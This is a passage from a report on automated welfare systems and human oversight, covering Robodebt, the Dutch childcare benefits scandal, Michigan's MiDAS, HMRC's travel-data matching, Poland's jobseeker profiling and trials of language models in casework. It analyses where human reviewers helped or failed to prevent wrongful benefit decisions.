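Some of the people who left may no longer have been entitled, so lower enrolment doesn't prove that every loss was a wrongful denial. But it is hard to see why entitlement would have fallen only in the automated counties, on the dates when the new system arrived. The fall in Medicaid enrolment also largely persisted after the state abandoned the system. People who lose a benefit may not realise that they could get it back, so they may stay off it even after the software is repaired.

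The 15, 24 and 4 per cent cannot be attributed to the software alone, because Indiana changed the website, the telephone service, the handling of documents and the employer of many staff at the same time. It also removed the caseworkers who could have noticed that a document was missing. Any of these changes could have caused people to lose their benefits. To isolate the software's effect, the state would have needed some counties that received the software and kept their caseworkers, and perhaps others that lost their caseworkers without receiving the software.

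Austria's family allowance also removed the official from most cases, but there the software took over the work of applying. In Indiana, claimants still had to supply the documents and lost the caseworker who had helped them do it. The natural experiment is strong evidence against that combination, and it suggests that agencies should reduce what claimants must do before they cut spending on caseworkers.

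### Simulating an AI check on food assistance

American states now have a strong financial reason to check food assistance more carefully. The federal government has always paid the full cost of the benefits, but under a law passed in 2025, a state will pay part of it from October 2027 if its payment error rate is 6 per cent or more. The rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by total benefits paid. Some states could owe more than a billion dollars a year.

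One way to reduce payment errors is to have an experienced official recheck a claim before the first payment. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) compares two ways of choosing which claims to recheck. A risk score ranks whole cases but doesn't show which part of a case to check. A language model could instead read the documents and flag a specific discrepancy.

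If a caseworker typed Mara's monthly wage as 1,900 instead of 900, her award would be zero instead of 500. A language model could catch the mistake by comparing the entry with her payslip. It could not find wages from a second job she had never mentioned, because nothing in the file would reveal them. A risk score might still rank such a case highly if similar households often have undeclared income.

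Chohlas-Wood simulated risk scores, AI flags, and a combination of the two on official records in which auditors had already identified the errors. In the combined method, reviewers check the flagged items first, starting with the riskiest cases. Under the main assumptions, using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as the combined method.

The simulation used assumptions in place of an actual AI. Chohlas-Wood took the errors that the auditors had found, decided which kinds a language model could in principle detect, and assumed that it would flag 80 per cent of those and that 80 per cent of all flags would be right. Reviewers would take 5 minutes over each flag and correct 80 per cent of the real errors. Without flags, they would need 10 minutes to check one part of a case, such as earned income, and would have an even chance of correcting any errors there.

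Much of the advantage follows from these numbers alone. Out of 100 flags, 80 are right and reviewers correct 64 errors in 500 minutes, or just under 8 minutes per correction. If reviewers instead make 100 ordinary checks, and a quarter of them concern a part of the case with an error, they correct 12.5 errors in 1,000 minutes, or 80 minutes per correction. Chohlas-Wood also cites a state whose experienced staff checked both earned and unearned income in less than 5 minutes. At that speed, the 80 minutes in this invented example would fall below 20. The study reports that its conclusions hold under a wide range of assumptions, including different review times, so the AI flags may well still take less time per correction, but the amount of time saved depends on figures that nobody has yet measured in a working office.

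An agency can use a simulation like this to decide whether a trial is worth the money and which quantities to measure. The simulation can't show how accurately a language model would read real case files, with their blurred payslips and contradictory letters, or how reviewers would react to the flags. In the model, a false flag wastes 5 minutes but never leads anyone to change a correct award. There is reason to doubt that assumption, because some Los Angeles caseworkers followed wrong suggestions on easy questions.

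A more basic gap is that the data cover only households that receive food assistance, so they include people who are paid too little but nobody whom the state wrongly refused. A state could meet its target while turning away more eligible people, or while families waited longer because of the extra review. To find out whether this happens, it could randomly choose which new claims get AI flags, as the Colorado county did with its scores, and count wrongful denials and late payments as well as payment errors.

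## Official inquiries and court cases after automated systems failed

Agencies that don't count wrongful denials sometimes learn about them years later from a court, an auditor or a public inquiry. Inquiries can demand internal documents and question ministers, so they often explain how a system went wrong in far more detail than a field trial could.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 current and former benefit recipients. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures come from the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026).

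The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, used software to compare the fortnightly earnings people had declared with the annual pay their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole financial year. But the law based each fortnight's benefit on what the person earned in that fortnight.

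Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefits with no earnings. The annual total is A$26,000, so the system assumes A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights. If the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by half of any earnings above A$150 (invented figures), the system concludes that the person should have received only A$175 each time. It infers a debt of

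$$13 \times 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 150) = 5{,}525$$

With the scheme's 10 per cent penalty, the government demands A$6,077.50 from someone who declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

Averaging also lowers the assumed earnings in the 13 working fortnights, but this doesn't offset the error because the person received no benefit then. If the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, the software would have put A$2,000 in the right fortnights and found no debt. People with short or casual jobs were therefore more at risk of a false debt than people with steady ones. An expert witness to the later inquiry, writing for Austaxpolicy, counted more than 20 changes to social security law since 1980 that encouraged recipients to take part-time and casual work.

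Officials had long matched tax and benefit records, treating a discrepancy between them only as a reason to investigate. According to the overview by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), they used to pick about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to say what it had paid and when.

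Robodebt demanded money from welfare recipients unless they could disprove the debt themselves. This could require payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact, so the department could have predicted that most people would end up with debts based on averaged income. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had such debts, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme.

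Many people knew or could have known that averaging was unlawful. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that it might not fit the legislation, and a brief to ministers in February 2015 said the law would have to change. The cabinet proposal a few weeks later did not mention averaging and said no legislation was needed. The proposal was part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme.

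People with the authority to check the scheme did not stop it either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the national government, examined it in 2017 and reported that its rules accurately reflected the law, after officials had given misleading explanations. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly set aside debts because an average cannot prove what somebody earned in a given fortnight. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

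The government did not back down until November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser confirmed the problem and a recipient took it to the Federal Court. It later refunded the money it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts. A settlement in 2021 added A$112 million, and the one that Beach approved in June 2026 provides up to A$475 million more. People who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 or apply for more by proving their losses. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and the individually assessed ones are expected to start in mid-2028.

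The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department while the cabinet proposal was being prepared and the other by misleading the ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Scott Morrison, the minister at the time of the proposal and later prime minister. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution, because their key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

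None of the Robodebt commission's 57 recommendations requires a person to approve each automated decision. The two that deal directly with automation call for a clear route to review, a plain explanation of how the system works, published rules that outside experts can inspect, and a body to audit such systems. Others call for the department to consult its frontline staff, publish tribunal decisions and tell cabinet whether a proposal needs new legislation. One lawyer, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, nevertheless took the inquiry's main message to be that "there should have been a human in the loop". That is a natural reading, since under the old process an officer would have caught most of the errors.

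There is also direct evidence that adding people would not have been enough. In 2015, before the online system was ready, staff ran the scheme by hand with the same fault. They used the same tax data and also raised debts against people who did not reply.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials made many of the harmful decisions themselves. The tax authority pays parents childcare benefit in advance and calculates the final amount later. For more than a decade, it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay money, often tens of thousands of euros. The risk score, the repayment rule and the conduct of officials each caused separate harm, though accounts of the scandal often blame an algorithm.

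From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for their risk of error or fraud. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) criticised the model for this and for its secrecy. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system gave no reasons for the scores, so they had to search for problems without knowing what had raised suspicion. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, in the model and elsewhere.

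The score could send an innocent family's file to an official, but the amount the family had to repay depended on how the authority read the law. Suppose a parent received 10,000 euros in benefit and had to pay 2,000 of the childcare costs, but could prove having paid only 1,500. A proportionate rule would reclaim a small part of the benefit, but the authority would reclaim all 10,000. The Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld this approach for years, then ruled in October 2019 that the law had always allowed a proportionate reduction. Judges had examined parents' cases individually and still approved full repayment because they believed the law required it.

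Officials' suspicions did much harm without any risk score. Investigators targeted whole childcare agencies that they believed were helping parents to cheat, and treated the agencies' customers as suspects. In 2014, they stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used one childminding agency before establishing what each family had done. Officials asked for evidence without saying what was missing, left objections unanswered for long periods, and labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, a label that shut them out of normal repayment plans.

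A Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law in handling childcare benefits. It held ministers, officials, parliament and the courts responsible, and the government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least 30,000 euros.

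Removing the nationality data would have made the selection of families fairer. But a family selected another way, even at random, could still have lost a whole year's benefit over a missing receipt. A proportionate rule would have protected far more families, though not those whose benefits officials stopped on a hunch.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Between 2013 and 2015, software called MiDAS looked for fraud in unemployment benefit claims in the US state of Michigan. When records from an employer and a claimant disagreed, it sent the claimant a short questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant didn't reply, the result could be an automatic finding of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the disputed sum. The software also spread earnings evenly over several weeks, much as Robodebt did.

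The state agency later reviewed its decisions. It found that 85 per cent of 40,195 fraud findings made by software alone were wrong, as were 44 per cent of 22,589 in which a person had played some part, for a total of about 44,000 false findings. The lower error rate suggests that people helped, although they may also have handled cases in which fraud was more likely. They were still a weak safeguard, since nearly half of the findings they were involved in were wrong. The state refunded money it had taken and agreed in 2022 to pay 20 million dollars to settle a class action.

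### South Africa's relief grant

The South African case concerns people who never received the Social Relief of Distress grant, which the government introduced in 2020 for adults with little or no income. The grant is now worth 370 rand a month. People could apply only online, and software checked applicants every month against government databases and their bank accounts. If more than 624 rand had come into an account, the software generally refused that month's grant.

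A person could go over the income limit without having any more to live on. For example, a woman's brother might send her 700 rand to buy school shoes for his daughter. The regulations counted such gifts and transfers as income, so the software was often applying the rule correctly. Some of the government databases were also out of date and showed people in jobs they had lost.

An applicant could appeal to an independent tribunal but could not give it new evidence, so the tribunal relied on much the same records that had led to the refusal. The woman, for example, could not have shown the tribunal a message from her brother explaining the 700 rand.

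The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the grant's rules. In January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria ruled for them. It rejected the online-only application, the broad definition of income, the reliance on bank and database checks, and the ban on new evidence. It also told the government to plan for raising the grant and the income limit. The government appealed, and judges heard the appeal in August 2026.

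The two organisations argued that the rules excluded millions of people in need. That estimate includes people who did not apply and people the regulations shut out, so it does not measure how many people software errors excluded. A court can strike down a rule without knowing how many people it harmed, but without that number this case is harder to compare with the others.

### British families who had supposedly emigrated

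In 2025, the British tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for thousands of families because travel records suggested that they had left the country. Parents have to report a move abroad and some don't, so HMRC gave its list of claimants to the Home Office, which matched them with information that airlines collect from passengers. These records show only who planned to travel, and Britain does not collect border data on people leaving. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who never boarded because their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

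HMRC knew the data had gaps. In a pilot in 2024, experienced staff first looked for signs that each parent was still working in Britain, such as wages in the payroll tax records. This removed 12 per cent of the matches before HMRC contacted the families. For the full launch in August 2025, HMRC had planned to use former tax credits staff, but they were not available in time. It used temporary workers instead, and moved the payroll check to the end of the process because the check required some judgement. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) traces this decision to a workshop of operational staff, analysts and policy staff. No senior official was in charge of the whole scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risk.

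The matching also changed to cover five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the launch. For trips to most European countries, HMRC now sent parents a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions instead of a six-page one. It stopped the payments as soon as it sent the letter.

HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries before it paused in October. Marks (2026), the head of HMRC, told members of parliament in a letter that by 27 July 2026 it had confirmed that about 14,400 of the families were eligible and decided that about 9,300 were not. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 families were eligible. Many people there fly out from Belfast and come home through Dublin and across the land border, so the records showed a departure and no return.

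The share of closed cases found ineligible rose from 8 per cent at the end of December to 41 per cent two months later, because HMRC cleared the obviously eligible families first. The current 39 per cent may still be too high, because HMRC treats parents who don't reply as ineligible, and some of them may be eligible. By July, HMRC had moved several hundred families from the ineligible group to the eligible one, mostly after they asked it to reconsider.

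HMRC apologised, restored the payments and backdated them. It had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people by April 2026. It estimates that the exercise saved £60 million.

If the payroll check had again removed 12 per cent of cases, it would have spared about 2,900 of the 14,400 eligible families. But HMRC told the auditors that, after bringing back a simpler version of the check, it had automatically restored payments to around 40 per cent of eligible claimants by mid-November. That would suggest the check could have spared about 5,800 families. On either estimate, most of the eligible families would still have lost their payments for a time.

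In the pilot, HMRC also stopped payments to about 1,400 families who turned out to be eligible, 39 per cent of those it investigated, even though the pilot had experienced staff and the payroll check. The main cause was the decision to suspend payments before asking questions. When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it put the payroll check back at the start, excluded people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland, and gave parents a month to reply before it stopped any payments.

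### Whether a reviewer would have prevented the harm

The table compares the five cases. The numbers of people affected are not directly comparable because the harm differed in severity. A British family might have lost a few months' child benefit that HMRC later repaid, while some Dutch parents lost their homes.

| Case | What the software did | What people did or could not do | People harmed | What had to change most |
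|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaged annual pay and raised debts | Officials stopped checking with employers, and tribunals could correct only single cases | About 433,000 | The use of averages as proof |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Scored applications for risk | Officials and judges enforced full repayment | More than 40,000 parents | The repayment rule and officials' conduct |
| Michigan | Made findings of fraud | Some officials confirmed false findings | About 44,000 false findings | The treatment of silence as fraud |
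| South African grant | Refused people after bank checks | The tribunal could not consider new evidence | No reliable count | The definition of income and the appeal rules |
| British child benefit | Matched claimants with travel records | Temporary staff could not do the payroll check | About 14,400 families | Suspension before enquiry |

In Robodebt, an official who had read the file of the person with 13 fortnights of work would probably have seen the mistake in minutes. The record showed benefits for half of the year and none for the other half, as expected when somebody loses a job. This is a strong case for having a reviewer, provided the reviewer may drop a debt for lack of evidence. However, staff running the manual version in 2015 were supposed to raise the debt if nobody replied.

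Those staff never carried out meaningful review, because they lacked the authority to change the result. Giving them that authority means changing the burden of proof, so that an official must have evidence of actual fortnightly earnings before claiming a debt. The software can then follow the same rule. It could stop whenever it has only an annual figure and send the file to someone who can telephone the employer. Reviewers would then be useful for finding the missing evidence, and the rule would also protect people whose files nobody has time to read.

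What an agency does when people don't reply matters most here, because so many don't. At the 40 per cent response rate of the Australian pilots, an agency that writes to 10,000 people will hear nothing from 6,000. Even a careful reviewer will approve all 6,000 debts if they only confirm that no answer has arrived. Michigan and Britain also acted against people who had not answered. HMRC's new one-month delay helps only parents who see the letter.

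An agency can't drop every case in which someone fails to reply, or people would learn to throw the letters away. It could first seek evidence elsewhere, as Australian officers once did from employers and HMRC did from payroll records. If it finds none, it has to decide who bears the risk of a mistake. Waiting to recover an old debt costs the government little, but continuing a monthly payment to someone who may have emigrated costs more, so suspending it after repeated attempts at contact is easier to defend.

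The savings target made the old Australian process almost impossible to keep. The government planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken 43 years at the former rate of about 20,000 files a year. Ministers could have hired many more officers, but that would have used up much of the expected saving, and careful officers would have rejected many of the debts the savings depended on. A rule requiring a reviewer for every debt would have come under the same pressure, and officials would probably have been given a quota and a few minutes per file.

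A savings target does not always lead to failure. HMRC also had one, and it found thousands of parents who were apparently no longer entitled. A target is riskier when an agency commits to the savings before checking how many cases are real. The Royal Commission recommended that departments document the assumptions behind savings estimates and show them to the finance department. Checking a few hundred randomly chosen files against employers' payslips before launch could have shown how often averaging was wrong.

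In South Africa, a reviewer bound by the same definition of income would have had to refuse the woman with the school shoes. Dutch judges were similarly bound while they thought the law required full repayment. Adding people to either process would have meant more people applying a bad rule. But British families were worse off once experienced officials were no longer involved, because those officials had a useful fact to check and the authority to close the case.

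In its response to the inquiry, the Australian government promised to put humans "back at the centre of human services". This could mean employing more officials, writing clearer letters, or pursuing only debts that people owe. The last of these would have mattered most to the 433,000 people affected.

### Why disasters are a poor sample

All five systems failed badly enough that courts, auditors or members of parliament examined them. Sweden's child allowance, fully automated since 1979, has not produced a comparable scandal, so nobody has held lengthy hearings on how it works. Reading only inquiries therefore gives the impression that automated welfare usually goes wrong.

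The same problem affects conclusions about reviewers. If 160 of 200 automated systems have no reviewer for individual cases, and 5 per cent of systems fail whether or not they have one, there will be eight failures without a reviewer and two with a reviewer. An investigator who studies only these ten failures may conclude that most of them happened because there was no reviewer, although reviewers made no difference. To see that the failure rates were the same, the investigator would also need to know about the 190 systems that worked.

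Inquiries are also more likely to examine some kinds of harm than others. A person with a false debt can take the debt letter to a lawyer or a journalist, but someone who gives up on an online form has no such evidence. South Africa's case reached court because organisations pursued it on behalf of people who were missing out, and many countries have no organisation that can afford to do this. After a disaster, investigators look for weak management and ignored warnings, but they might find the same problems in agencies that avoided disaster by luck.

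Inquiries are still good evidence of how a failure can happen. The Royal Commission obtained more than 958,000 documents, and no survey or experiment would have revealed what officials left out of the cabinet proposal. One well-documented case is also enough to disprove a general claim, such as that a right of appeal will end a faulty rule.

Inquiries and court cases provide much less evidence about how often failures happen or what would have prevented them. To study those questions, researchers need comparisons like the one in Indiana, where some counties kept their caseworkers while others lost them. Among these five cases, HMRC's pilot and launch come closest, because the same agency used the same kind of data with and without an early check by experienced staff. The National Audit Office estimated that 54 per cent of the matches HMRC investigated in the pilot were ineligible, compared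 with 38 per cent after the launch. But the travel period and the letters also changed, and HMRC attributes the fall to its later decision to let parents confirm by telephone, without documents, that they still lived in Britain.

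## Studies of caseworkers using deployed systems

Inquiries and court cases are mostly about systems that failed badly. To learn how officials use software day to day, researchers have interviewed them, watched them work and used system records to count how often they changed the software's results. Officials can explain in interviews why they accepted a result, though they may describe themselves as more careful than they are. System records don't show how often officials should have changed a result. Researchers had both interviews and system records for Poland's profiling of unemployed people, and a court eventually forced the government to disclose the scoring rules.

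### Three profiles in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, software sorted Poland's jobseekers into three "assistance profiles" on the basis of 24 questions. Eight of the answers came from existing records, such as age, sex and length of unemployment, and a counsellor filled in the other sixteen during an interview. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, including one point for being a woman, and a higher total was supposed to mean that the person was harder to employ. A total above 22 led to the second profile and a total above 59 to the third, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*

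People in the first profile could mainly use the job placement service. Those in the second could apply for the widest range of help, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs. Those in the third, about 30 per cent of the total, could not use the regular programmes, and job centres rarely ran the special ones meant for them. People in this third group kept free health insurance without having to look for work, which some may have preferred.

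Officially, the software only gave advice. Using ministry figures, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that almost half of the counsellors had changed a profile at least once, but that they changed only 0.58 per cent of all profiles. Later research put the share below 4 per cent. The counsellors are unlikely to have agreed with nearly all the profiles they left unchanged. In a government evaluation cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed.

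Most research on why people accept bad advice from software focuses on human psychology. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that this research has neglected the circumstances in which officials work. The mixed-methods study of the Polish system identifies four groups of factors that shaped how staff reviewed the system's results: policy, organisation, technology and professionalism.

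The ministry gave counsellors the final say, which conflicted with its aim of uniform decisions in job centres across the country. Government policy also limited what counsellors could achieve by changing someone's profile. Moving a person from the third profile to the second only gave them the right to apply for programmes, and job centres did not have enough money for everyone eligible.

Job centre counsellors had little time to reconsider a result. In 2014, there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. That December, interviews averaged 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per required question. They often took place in shared offices, where few people would want to discuss an illness or a debt. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff also feared trouble from their supervisors if anybody later questioned a change.

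The software made it even harder for counsellors to disagree with a profile. A counsellor who changed one had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and a green message warned that the system recorded every change. If the justification took three minutes to write (a hypothetical figure), it would have lengthened an average appointment by more than half.

Professionalism presumably includes knowing how to get a useful answer to a badly worded question. One experienced counsellor described having to explain a confusing question and "steer" the conversation, while others may have just read the question aloud.

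The Polish evidence can't show which of these factors mattered most. They probably reinforced one another, so that abolishing the written justification, for example, would have achieved little in offices where counsellors still had only five minutes per person.

### Decisions that the override count missed

Counsellors had much more influence than the figure of 0.58 per cent suggests, because they chose the answers that went into the score. The ministry advised them not to show people the possible answers, in case people lied to get more help. Counsellors therefore asked an open question and matched the reply to an option on the screen.

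Many replies didn't fit the available answers. The question about what made it difficult to take up work had 22 answers, but none for homelessness or a criminal record. When a homeless person's only problem seemed to be the lack of an address, one counsellor ticked "too much competition". If the problem was hygiene, the counsellor ticked poor job-seeking skills and self-presentation. Another question was about what people would do to improve their chances. Someone might accept a long commute if the wage was good, but the counsellor could only tick the commute or leave it blank.

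A counsellor's choice of one answer could determine a person's profile. Suppose Mara registers at a Polish job centre and has 55 points from the other questions. The counsellor asks whether she expects to find work soon, and she says, "Not without help." If the counsellor ticks that she has a chance but needs support, Mara gets no more points and stays in the second profile. If the counsellor ticks that she has no chance and the agency should find her a job, Mara gets 7 points. With a total of 62, she moves to the third profile and loses access to the regular programmes. Neither choice would be recorded as an override. Mara could not see which answer the counsellor had ticked, and she had no right to appeal against her profile. Some unemployed people the researchers interviewed did not know which profile they had.

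This hidden discretion did not always work in people's favour. Staff sometimes made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile, whatever the software calculated. The ministry also told counsellors in its training material that they could change a profile if a person's attitude seemed inconsistent with the answers, which encouraged them to use overrides against people they distrusted. New Zealand lets staff replace an automated decision only with a more favourable one. That rule would prevent these overrides, but it wouldn't stop a counsellor from ticking an unfavourable answer.

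The government abolished profiling in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified in law which personal data the tool could use. The ruling did not concern how rarely counsellors changed the results.

### Why workers in Allegheny County disagreed with the score

Cheng and colleagues estimate that Allegheny County's workers, by disagreeing with their software, halved the racial gap in investigations that it would have produced alone. The study combined four years of decisions with interviews. Workers said they disagreed with the score mainly because they tried to assess a family's situation as a whole and because they adjusted for what they believed the algorithm got wrong.

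Suppose a teacher reports that a boy came to school without a winter coat, and his family has a high score because of several old reports. A worker may find that those reports concerned an adult who has since moved out. The old reports still raise the score, but the worker has good reason to give them less weight.

The interviews make it plausible that reasoning of this kind narrowed the racial gap, but they can't prove it, because a worker might sincerely describe a hunch as a holistic assessment. The workers' decisions also had a less clear effect on the accuracy of predictions than on the gap.

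Caseworkers in another child welfare agency had less room to disagree than those in Allegheny County, according to a summary of a two-year study published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The law required them to use algorithms to assess children's mental health, choose foster carers and set the carers' pay, although they had no statistical training. The tools often did not account for the agency's practical limits, and might, for instance, recommend a type of foster home that had no vacancies.

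*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) reviews research suggesting that when caseworkers think such a tool is wrong, some override it and others change the information they enter until it produces the result they want. An agency that prohibits overrides may therefore get more false data. False data is worse than an override in one respect, because it stays in the family's file and can affect later decisions.

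### A Dutch tool that caseworkers are free to reject

Avola is a rule-based system that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Legal experts check that its rules match the law. According to the city's public register of algorithms, a caseworker always makes the final decision.

De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, examined how this safeguard could fail. They used a method from industrial safety engineering, which starts with a harm to prevent, such as the wrongful denial of a benefit. The analysts map everyone who could prevent the harm and the information each person receives. They then look for circumstances in which one of these people would fail to act or would act wrongly. Eight people took part in the interviews and workshops: four from the city administration, two from the municipal ombudsman's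 office and two from civil society organisations.

In one of the resulting scenarios, an entry in a government database is out of date, so Avola applies the law correctly to the wrong facts and recommends a refusal. The caseworker could reject the recommendation, but may assume that software which "implements the law" doesn't make mistakes. A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register could not show the conditions under which caseworkers decide. The researchers suggest that caseworkers may be short of time and may have to justify any disagreement in a report that quality assurance staff then check, so agreeing would be quicker and attract less attention.

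The scenario is hypothetical, and none of the eight participants was a caseworker, so the study is not evidence that Avola's users behave this way. But the Polish counsellors worked under very similar pressures and rarely changed a result. The city could test the scenario by comparing how long caseworkers take to accept and to reject a recommendation, and by asking them what happens after they reject one.

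The study's firmest finding is that the city did not know how often Avola made errors. The city's own assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights contained no error rate, and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. If the city handles each complaint separately and nobody counts them, ten caseworkers could each correct the same fault without anyone realising that the rule needs changing, and an eleventh might miss the fault.

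### Who chooses the claims that British officials review

In another British scheme, software will help choose which claims officials examine, and the officials will then make the final decision. The Department for Work and Pensions set up Targeted Case Review in 2022 to find incorrect Universal Credit claims, according to the government's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). The department has called it the most significant part of its plan against fraud, as Stevens notes in *DWP's Targeted Case Review* for CPAG. Millions of claimants will face a review in the coming years.

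The department is now testing a machine-learning model that helps to select Universal Credit claims for review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department promises that a member of staff will always decide the outcome, but this promise does not cover the selection. The department controls what the model looks for and keeps some of the criteria confidential to protect the benefit system from abuse. This is understandable, since a fraudster could use a full list to avoid detection, but it also means that a claimant picked because of a mistaken record may never find out that the record is wrong.

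A review takes up a claimant's time and causes worry, and an official who finds the claim correct can't undo that. Only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error, according to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of the scheme, draws on interviews with 22 people who had been reviewed. Interviews can reveal burdens that the department doesn't record, but 22 of them can't establish the average burden.

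Better selection of cases could reduce the burden on claimants. Suppose each review takes a claimant four hours (an invented figure). At the current rate, 1,000 reviews find 210 errors and take a total of 3,160 hours from the 790 people whose payments were correct. If a model raised the share of reviews that find an error to 30 per cent, the department could find the same 210 errors with 700 reviews. Only 490 people with correct payments would then be reviewed, and they would spend 1,960 hours. But if the department kept doing 1,000 reviews, it would find 300 errors and review 700 people whose payments were correct. The benefit to claimants depends on both the model and how many reviews the department decides to do. The department has a reason to do many, since it credits the reviews with saving £1.7 billion.

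The model could also concentrate reviews on certain groups. The Administrative Fairness Lab says that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants who were not from the UK. Officials' decisions may not correct this pattern, even if they are all right. Suppose two groups of 10,000 claimants each have an error rate of 10 per cent, but the department reviews 3,000 people in the first group and 1,000 in the second. Officials will find 300 errors in the first group and 100 in the second. A model trained on these totals, with unreviewed claims counted as correct, will rate the first group as three times as risky. The department could avoid this mistake by reviewing some claims chosen at random and comparing the groups' error rates.

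### Standard assessments for disability support in Australia

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support such as personal care and therapy, is moving towards standardised assessments. Under the older arrangements, officials considered which supports were reasonable and necessary for each person. Amendments to the scheme's law in 2024 provide for a standard assessment of each person's needs, from which the agency calculates a budget by a prescribed method.

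Staff keep some discretion in the assessment, because someone still has to interpret what a disabled person says and does, as the Polish counsellors had to interpret people's replies. They have much less discretion over the size of the budget, because the method determines it from the assessment. An official who thinks the budget is too low therefore has to question the assessment.

The amendments allow a replacement assessment, which can help if the first assessor misunderstood something. For example, a man with epilepsy might be assessed after an unusually good month, and a second assessor could record how often he normally has seizures. But if the method sets budgets too low for people with frequent seizures, a second assessment will produce the same inadequate budget, because assessors cannot change the method.

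### Language models and case notes

Public agencies are also trying out language models. AUTO-WELF (2025), a European research project on automated welfare, observes that caseworkers must keep adapting their work to new systems, often while their tasks and responsibilities are changing too. For instance, a caseworker who used to read a whole file might become responsible for checking a summary of it.

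Moon and colleagues worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that was concerned it kept some families under supervision for too long. Caseworkers there agree on a plan with each family that includes goals, such as a parent learning to control his anger. The caseworkers then record visits, calls and discussions in case notes. The researchers tested whether Llama 3.1, a language model they could run locally to protect the families' data, could identify notes containing information about the goals. They labelled a set of notes by hand to check its answers, and used a second program to sort the notes by theme.

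The tools could help track progress and signal when a case was departing from its plan. They failed to detect developments that take social work training to recognise, which is where the caseworkers would most have wanted help. For example, a model might easily find the note that a father has completed an anger management course but miss the significance of three notes in which his daughter goes quiet when he enters the room.

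Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, so a newer one might well detect the daughter's silence, but it could not detect something the caseworker saw and never wrote down. The study also analysed existing notes, so it does not show how caseworkers would use the results when deciding about a family. Moon and colleagues cite other research in which homelessness caseworkers saw value in summaries of case notes. But if caseworkers read only the notes or summaries that a model selects, they will not be able to judge what it leaves out, much as the British model will limit which claims officials see.

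### What officials need besides authority

In all of these systems except the compulsory child welfare tools, officials had some formal power over the result or the information behind it. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub's *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), a report on American public benefits, says that whoever oversees a system should have "actual power to intercede" in its decisions. The studies support the European Data Protection Supervisor's advice that reviewers need time, information and the freedom to disagree. They also point to three more conditions:

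- A different decision has to lead to different treatment. Pokharel and colleagues found that caseworkers' exceptions in St. Louis followed the supply of free places, and a Polish counsellor could not give someone a training course that the job centre had no money for.
- Somebody has to collect overrides and complaints and look for patterns, so that the agency corrects a faulty rule for everyone.
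- The official has to become involved before the claimant bears most of the cost.

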